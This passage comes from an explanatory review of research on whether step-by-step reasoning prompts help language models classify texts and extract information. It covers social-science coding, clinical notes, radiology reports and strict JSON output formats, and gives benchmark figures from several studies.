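| Tree of thoughts | 0.235 | 0.155 |

The first measure is unfair to the reasoning methods, which scored badly on it. They returned only a label, with no probability, so there was no threshold to adjust. In an earlier experiment, direct prompting scored just 0.236 when it too returned only a label, so most of the gap in the first column comes from discarding the probabilities. In the second column, where only the labels count, the two chain-of-thought methods did slightly better than direct prompting.

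A fairer test would measure the label probabilities after the reasoning, as Chegini and colleagues did. Until someone runs that test on these reviews, the case for direct prompting here rests on its lower cost and the ease of getting a usable score from it. A reviewer worried about missing a relevant article needs that score to lower the threshold.

A language model may also not be the best tool. In this study, with a few hundred to a few thousand labeled abstracts per review, a naïve Bayes classifier, a simple method that counts words, scored about 0.5, and a tuned random forest, another conventional method, reached 0.55. Both need far less computing power than a language model, but they depend on labeled data that a new review may not have.

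### Coding psychological and political texts

Social scientists often label texts for concepts that have precise definitions in their field. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (Anglin, Milan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 on three of these concepts. One was gratitude in Reddit posts. The other two were finding something positive in a bad experience and *negative core beliefs* (sweeping negative judgments about oneself, others or the world), both in personal writing by young women with mental health diagnoses.

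The team first wrote several versions of each definition, instruction and coding rule, and combined them at random into 50 prompts per idea. They used a third of the texts to find the best and worst prompts, and another third to compare prompting techniques. For step-by-step prompting, they told the model to state what it noticed in the text before giving a label. The table shows F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for prompts without examples.

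| Idea | Model | Worst prompt | Best prompt | Best prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Gratitude | Llama 3.3 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Positive meaning | GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Positive meaning | Llama 3.3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Negative core beliefs | GPT-5.4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Negative core beliefs | Llama 3.3 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

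Choosing a good prompt raised F1 by 0.17 on average. Reasoning changed F1 by −0.02 to +0.06, and the gains were concentrated in negative core beliefs, the hardest idea to identify. None of the changes from reasoning was statistically significant, but the samples were too small to detect modest effects.

Reasoning could also make classification much worse. With the worst prompt for negative core beliefs, adding labeled examples raised GPT-5.4's F1 from 0.55 to 0.81, but when the examples also showed reasoning before each label, F1 fell to 0.45. With the best prompt, examples that gave the label before the explanation produced the highest F1, 0.91. A researcher who wants explanations in the examples can therefore also try putting the label first.

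Anglin and colleagues also compared token use on 70 texts at different settings of GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning. With reasoning off, the model averaged 7 output tokens per text and had an F1 of 0.89. It averaged 196 tokens and scored 0.87 at low effort, and 361 tokens and 0.86 at medium effort. With so few texts, the differences in F1 could be due to chance, but medium effort used about 50 times as many tokens as no reasoning, with no sign of a benefit.

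Some labels are hard because the text leaves out information that the labeler needs. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) discusses how to identify a writer's position on a person or policy, which can differ from the emotion in the text. For example, "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" is cheerful but opposes Trump. A chain of thought might help a model distinguish position from emotion, as it can help with irony.

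Step-by-step prompting cannot reliably supply missing context. In one dataset that Burnham examined, two tweets supported the television network Univision, which had fallen out with Trump. Human labelers marked one as opposing Trump and the other as neutral, apparently because only the first tweet's labelers knew about the dispute. In Burnham's own data, human coders disagreed about 19.5% of the documents that mentioned Trump and 34.0% of those that did not. On such texts, a model reasoning step by step may argue confidently for one reading when the text supports several.

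Burnham rated generative models poorly on cost and reproducibility and recommended starting with small models that judge whether a text implies a given statement. Generative models have become much cheaper since 2023. Reproducibility is still a concern with reasoning because sampling a new chain of reasoning can change the label for the same text.

### Testing at the threshold that will be used

Because the effect of reasoning varies with the model, the task and the threshold, the only dependable way to choose a method is to test on labeled texts from the intended use. The test should compare direct prompting, reasoning and, where probabilities are available, the average of the two. It should also measure what the user cares about. For a safety filter, that might be recall at a 1% false positive rate, and for a literature review, the number of abstracts people must read to find 95% of the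 relevant ones.

A strict threshold requires a large test set. If a classifier flags 5 of 500 safe messages, its measured false positive rate is 1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If it flags 100 of 10,000, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. Safe messages are usually plentiful, so collecting more is often easy. Unsafe ones are scarcer, and with only 100 of them, a measured recall of 40% has an uncertainty of about plus or minus 10 percentage points.

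The texts used to choose a prompt and threshold should not also be used for the final measurement, because a choice that happens to suit those texts will look better than it is. Anglin and colleagues set aside a third of their texts for the final measurement. For negative core beliefs, the prompt that scored 0.91 during development scored 0.85 on those texts.

A threshold is also specific to one model and one prompt. When Chegini and colleagues changed their safety prompt to ask for a stated confidence, QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning rose from 8.1% to 16.8%, even though they still measured it from the label probabilities. Users need to set the threshold again when the prompt's wording or the model changes.

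## Step-by-step prompting in information extraction

Information extraction is the task of filling in a form with facts from a document. A hospital might want the drugs, doses and diagnoses from every discharge letter, and an accountant might want the date and total of every invoice. The answer is usually in the document, so the model mainly has to find and copy it, whereas in a mathematics problem it has to work out something new.

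Suppose a letter says "Plavix 75 mg daily. Aspirin stopped. Father had a stroke," and the form asks for the patient's current drugs and past illnesses. A model reasoning step by step might add a stroke to the patient's history, because doctors often prescribe Plavix after one. It might also drop the dose, or replace "Plavix" with its generic name, clopidogrel, which is medically correct but counts as wrong if the scoring program requires an exact match. But the reasoning could also help the model notice that the father, not the patient, had the stroke.

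All of these affect the *content* of the answer. An answer can also fail because of its *format*, when the value is right but the receiving program cannot read it. Many programs expect JSON, a notation that pairs each field with a value, as in {"drug": "Plavix", "dose": "75 mg"}, and a sentence of explanation before the opening bracket can be enough to break them. If unreadable answers count as wrong, then

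measured accuracy = share of answers that are readable × accuracy of the readable answers

If 99% of a model's direct answers are readable and 80% of those are right, the model scores 79%. If reasoning raises accuracy on the readable answers to 85% but lowers the share that are readable to 90%, the score falls to 76.5%, even though the model understood the documents better.

### Ninety-five models on clinical text

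The largest comparison so far comes from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*. They tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from health records, case reports and online consultations. For each task, one prompt asked for the answer alone and another asked the model to solve it "in a step-by-step fashion" first. On average, 82 of the 95 models did worse with the step-by-step prompt. The others gained at most 2.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

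The tasks come from a benchmark that Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe in *BRIDGE*. They also put five randomly chosen worked examples in the prompt, which improved results for 91 of the 95 models. The table compares average scores for four of the strongest models.

| Model | Direct | With reasoning | With five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 | 53.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | 51.4 |
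| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | 52.6 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 43.8 | 40.5 | 55.5 |

These averages combine eight types of task, only some of which are extraction. With direct prompts, the best score was 87.6 for judging whether one statement follows from another, 70.9 for classification, 49.4 for finding and labeling medical terms, and 31.8 for event extraction, where the model must also get details such as timing and severity right. Assigning standard medical codes was hardest, at 9.9, since the codes are often not in the text. Wu, Gu and colleagues found that examples were especially useful for the two extraction tasks, probably because they show what counts as a match. The 86.3% figure uses each model's average over all the tasks, so a model that did worse overall could still have done better at extraction.

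Weaker models lost a larger share of their scores. The weakest fifth of the models lost an average of 9.9%, and the strongest fifth lost 5.8%. The strongest fifth lost more points, though, about 2.4 compared with about 1.7 for the weakest, because their original scores were much higher.

The main runs used one generic reasoning prompt. Wu, Xie and colleagues also tested four other pairs of prompts on four models and found similar losses, averaging 2.0 to 3.1 points, so the exact wording does not explain the result. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 are a bigger complication, because they already reason without being asked, and the study measures the effect of also asking them for an explanation. Some of the losses may also come from formatting errors. Several smaller and medical models often gave invalid responses, and one of these, BioMistral-7B, lost 47% of its score when asked to reason.

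### What the reasoning added and left out

Wu, Xie and colleagues tested whether longer chains did more harm by dividing each model's answers into ten equal groups by reasoning length. They compared scores with and without reasoning on the same items. GPT-4o's relative loss grew from about 5% for the shortest chains to about 15% for the longest. Using the same items rules out the simplest explanation, that long chains just occur on harder questions. But a model may also produce longer chains for notes it has trouble interpreting, so the length could be a result of the problem instead of its cause.

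Comparing different models gives the opposite pattern. Recent large models that wrote more tended to score higher on English classification tasks. Many of these models were reasoning models, whose long chains reflect their training.

The researchers also measured how closely the reasoning kept to the document. A program listed the medical concepts in the input, Cₓ, and in the reasoning, Cᵣ, and calculated two scores:

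overlap = |Cᵣ ∩ Cₓ| / |Cᵣ ∪ Cₓ|

coverage = |Cᵣ ∩ Cₓ| / |Cₓ|

The vertical bars count concepts, ∩ selects those in both lists, and ∪ combines the lists. If a note contains four concepts and the reasoning mentions two of them plus one new one, coverage is 2/4, or 0.5, and overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. Adding a new concept lowers only the overlap, while dropping one from the note lowers both scores. Reasoning harmed performance less when either score was high. This fits the idea that additions and omissions cause the losses, though neither measure can detect reasoning that attributes the right illness to the wrong person.

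Reasoning chains that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count. OpenAI's o3 also checked the reasoning of four models for errors. It found unsupported or medically false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains and in 23% to 28% of the other three models' chains. Omissions were rare except in Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model that left out important facts in 88% of its chains. A clinical expert who reviewed a sample of 200 agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 flagged, and noticed that models sometimes treated a past illness as current. These checks covered two diagnosis tasks and one task of predicting whether a patient would die, so the error rates may not apply to plain extraction.

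### Clearer questions helped more than reasoning

Reasoning makes little difference when a strong model answers a simple question about a short report. In *Comparative performance of large language models in structuring head CT radiology reports*, Takita, Walston and colleagues (2025) asked three models whether each of 3,949 Japanese reports mentioned bleeding inside the skull or a skull fracture. Accuracy was between 97% and 99% with direct prompting, reasoning, and majority voting over several reasoning chains. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro improved significantly with reasoning, and its F1 score rose by about 0.01 on each question.

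GPT-4o missed 11% to 12% of the bleeding cases regardless of the prompt. Phrases such as "unchanged hemorrhage" led models to miss bleeding, while mentions of bleeding outside the skull caused false alarms. A rule for handling these phrases might help more than a general request to reason.

In *Implementing a Resource-Light and Low-Code Large Language Model System for Information Extraction* (2025), Dennstädt, Fauser and colleagues used five open models to fill in a 79-field form from 61 German-language mammography reports. Each field had a fixed list of possible values, such as "left", "right" and "unknown". The system chose the value to which the model gave the highest probability, so every answer was in a valid format and the scores reflect only content.

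The default prompt contained a general instruction, the field's name and its possible values. The clearer prompt identified the text as a mammography report, included a precise question about it and supplied the start of the model's answer. The table shows the share of fields each model filled correctly.

| Model | Default prompt | With reasoning | One example | Three examples | Clearer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
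| Rombos | 72.9% | 76.3% | 67.5% | 57.1% | 85.3% |
| Lamarck | 68.5% | 72.1% | 65.0% | 55.4% | 81.6% |
| Li | 64.7% | 65.9% | 64.3% | 45.2% | 77.4% |
| Solar Preview | 61.6% | 55.3% | 45.3% | 58.5% | 64.7% |
| Phi-4 | 59.2% | 49.8% | 30.9% | 32.3% | 65.0% |

Reasoning helped three models and hurt two, while the clearer prompt helped all five. Rombos and Li are versions of the same Qwen model, so their gains from reasoning are not fully independent. The team had no second set of reports to confirm the results.

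Examples lowered every score, although they had helped almost every model on BRIDGE. Dennstädt and colleagues suggest that the examples overloaded these fairly small models, because each one contained an entire report.

With the clearer prompts, Rombos gave its chosen value a relative probability above 99.9% for 44% of the fields, and it was right on 94.5% of those. A hospital could accept such answers and have a person check the rest. Reasoning might make this harder, since it can push the probabilities of wrong answers close to 100% as well.

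Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, reached a similar conclusion about clear instructions while preparing a study of lung disease notes. They tried simple questions, reasoning prompts and lists of rules on notes from ten patients, and the rules worked best. The rules for identifying hospital stays for breathing problems listed what counted, such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and excluded emergency room visits. A lung specialist then corrected the rules until GPT-4o answered every question on the ten notes correctly.

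The team used these prompts to test 12 models on ten yes-or-no questions about each of 100 other patients. Seven models were about as accurate as the three specialists, who averaged 96.2% accuracy when measured against the consensus they later reached. The comparison between rules and reasoning used only ten notes and one model, but the 100-patient test shows that carefully written rules can work on new notes and with other models.

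### When the answer has to be worked out

Some requests that look like extraction require calculation. In *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026) gave models tables of emergency visits with 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns. The models had to produce a number that was not in the table, either by counting the rows that met one condition or by filtering the rows by several conditions and counting those left.

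| Model | Counting, direct | Counting, with reasoning | Filtering, direct | Filtering, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.6% | 77.6% | 49.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.4% | 70.4% | 46.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.0% | 72.3% | 35.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1% | 42.4% | 21.9% | 35.8% |

Reasoning helped every model here, as it usually does with arithmetic and logic. It worked less well on longer tables. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 95% on tables with the fewest rows to below 60% on those with the most, while adding columns reduced accuracy much less.

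With a third prompt, the models had to write a Python program, which a computer then ran on the table. GPT-4o and the Qwen models were nearly perfect at filtering this way, although each had only 50 attempts. Other models failed because their output was in the wrong format. Llama-3.3-70B had the best filtering score with reasoning, but 98% of its responses to the programming prompt were not valid JSON. For Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning reduced invalidly formatted answers on the counting task from 96% to 32%.

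Finding mistakes in a report also takes more than copying, because the reader has to compare its parts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RadCoT*, wrote a prompt that leads the model through six checks:

1. anatomy, including left and right
2. measurements and units
3. consistency between sections
4. agreement between the detailed findings and the conclusion
5. missing information
6. terminology

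The evaluation used 1,200 radiology reports, 900 of which contained errors that hospital staff had found. Across seven models, the average F1 was 0.77 with a simple request to list errors and 0.85 with the six checks. The gain was 0.18 for missing or unsupported findings but only 0.05 for numerical errors, which the models already caught fairly well. The six checks increased processing time by 68%.

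Prescribing the steps also worked better than a general request to reason. GPT-4o scored 0.88 with the simple prompt, 0.90 with general reasoning and 0.93 with RadCoT. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.86 with general reasoning and 0.89 with RadCoT. Part of this advantage may come from telling the model what to look for, because several of the checks closely match the error categories in the scoring. A prompt that listed the checks without asking for reasoning would have tested this.

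Three quarters of the reports in the experiment contained errors, far more than in normal practice. Li and colleagues estimate that if 5% of reports had errors, the system would flag 123 of every 1,000 reports, and only about 37 of those would contain an error. A radiologist would still have to review each flag.

### Making the model quote its evidence

A model can also use steps to check the form after filling it in. In *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023) sent the same model four separate requests. Their example task is to list a patient's diagnoses.

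1. *Extract*: The model lists hypertension.
2. *Look for omissions*: It adds a mass on the right adrenal gland and liver fibrosis.
3. *Quote evidence*: It finds the words in the note that relate to each diagnosis. The quotation for liver fibrosis shows that doctors had ruled it out.
4. *Prune*: It removes liver fibrosis and keeps the other two.

A prompt for the third request could be "For each diagnosis, copy the exact words in the note that support it."

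The second and fourth requests pull in opposite directions, as the results for extracting drug names with GPT-3.5 show.

| Requests after extraction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| Look for omissions | 0.881 | 0.946 | 0.913 |
| Prune | 0.949 | 0.916 | 0.932 |
| All three | 0.942 | 0.928 | 0.935 |

When asked what was missing, the model found more drugs but also added wrong ones, so F1 fell unless it then pruned the list. Asking about omissions was the most useful addition on long hospital summaries, where a single reading misses more. That request alone raised GPT-4's F1 for assigning diagnosis and procedure codes from 0.487 to 0.517, and using all three requests raised it to 0.533.

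Gero and colleagues report an average gain of 0.056 in F1 across their tasks and three models. Most gains were smaller, and a few large ones raised the average. For example, GPT-4 improved from 0.419 to 0.530 at naming the treatments compared in clinical trials, but only from 0.884 to 0.910 on drug names. Putting all the instructions into one prompt scored slightly lower than plain extraction, so separate prompts seem to matter here as they did for Chain-of-Verification.

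The quotations let a person check an answer without rereading the whole document. In the trial abstracts, 93% of GPT-4's quotations overlapped with passages that human annotators had marked as describing a treatment. Those passages made up less than 3.7% of the text, so chance cannot explain the overlap. A program can also check that a quotation appears in the document and so catch invented ones, but this check doesn't show whether the quotation supports the answer. For example, a model could accurately quote "Father had a stroke" as evidence that the patient had one.

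Later systems train models to find the evidence before they answer. *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries* uses one stage to extract the relevant passages and another to answer questions about them. The best model for the second stage averaged 95% accuracy when trained separately for each language, and models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did about equally well. Leaving out training reports in the target language hurt extraction considerably more than answering, so extraction may be harder to transfer to a new language.

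### Strict output formats

A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt or force the model to produce it. The usual way to force it is *constrained decoding*, in which a program blocks any token that would break the format. If A is the set of permitted tokens, the probability of each permitted token t becomes

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(a), summed over all tokens a in A

Suppose the model is about to write "The patient takes", and the opening bracket of a JSON record has a probability of only 2%. Permitting only the bracket raises its probability to 100%, so the model has to continue from an opening it would rarely have chosen. If the prompt had already asked for JSON, the bracket might have had a probability of 98%, and forcing it would change little.

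This may explain why researchers disagree about the harm. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that structured output lowered the accuracy of most open models, whether requested or enforced, while recent closed models largely avoided the loss. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that when the prompt already asks for the same format, enforcement removes only invalid answers. In its experiments, enforcement in that case beat free output, although reasoning inside JSON could still be worse than reasoning freely.

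The effect of JSON output on accuracy varies greatly between models. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking three models for JSON changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen scored just 27% in an early test because a length limit, unrelated to JSON, cut off its reasoning.

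Strict formats are particularly harmful when they leave the model no room to reason. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics problems. Requiring valid JSON lowered accuracy by 9 points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy dropped to 10% when the model had to put its answer straight into the fields of a function call, without writing any reasoning first. Copying a dose from a letter needs far less reasoning, so extraction should lose less accuracy. For tasks that need reasoning, *The Format Tax* found that letting the model reason freely and then convert its answer to the required format recovered most of the lost accuracy.

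Enforcing a format also cannot make a value correct. If a form requires a number for the dose and the letter doesn't include one, the model has to invent it. The form therefore needs an option such as "not stated", like the "unknown" option in the mammography study.

*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) measured how well models produce records such as orders and invoices. Enforcing JSON raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75%, but lowered the accuracy of the much larger Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0% on the first attempt. The tests compared output formats and did not compare direct prompts with reasoning prompts.

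Few studies outside medicine compare the two kinds of prompt on extraction. *Does Explicit Reasoning Help in Finance?* includes one extraction task, finding named entities in financial text, and two classification tasks. Clinical notes are full of abbreviations and old diagnoses, while invoices and contracts pose different difficulties, so the losses that Wu, Xie and colleagues found may be larger or smaller on business documents.
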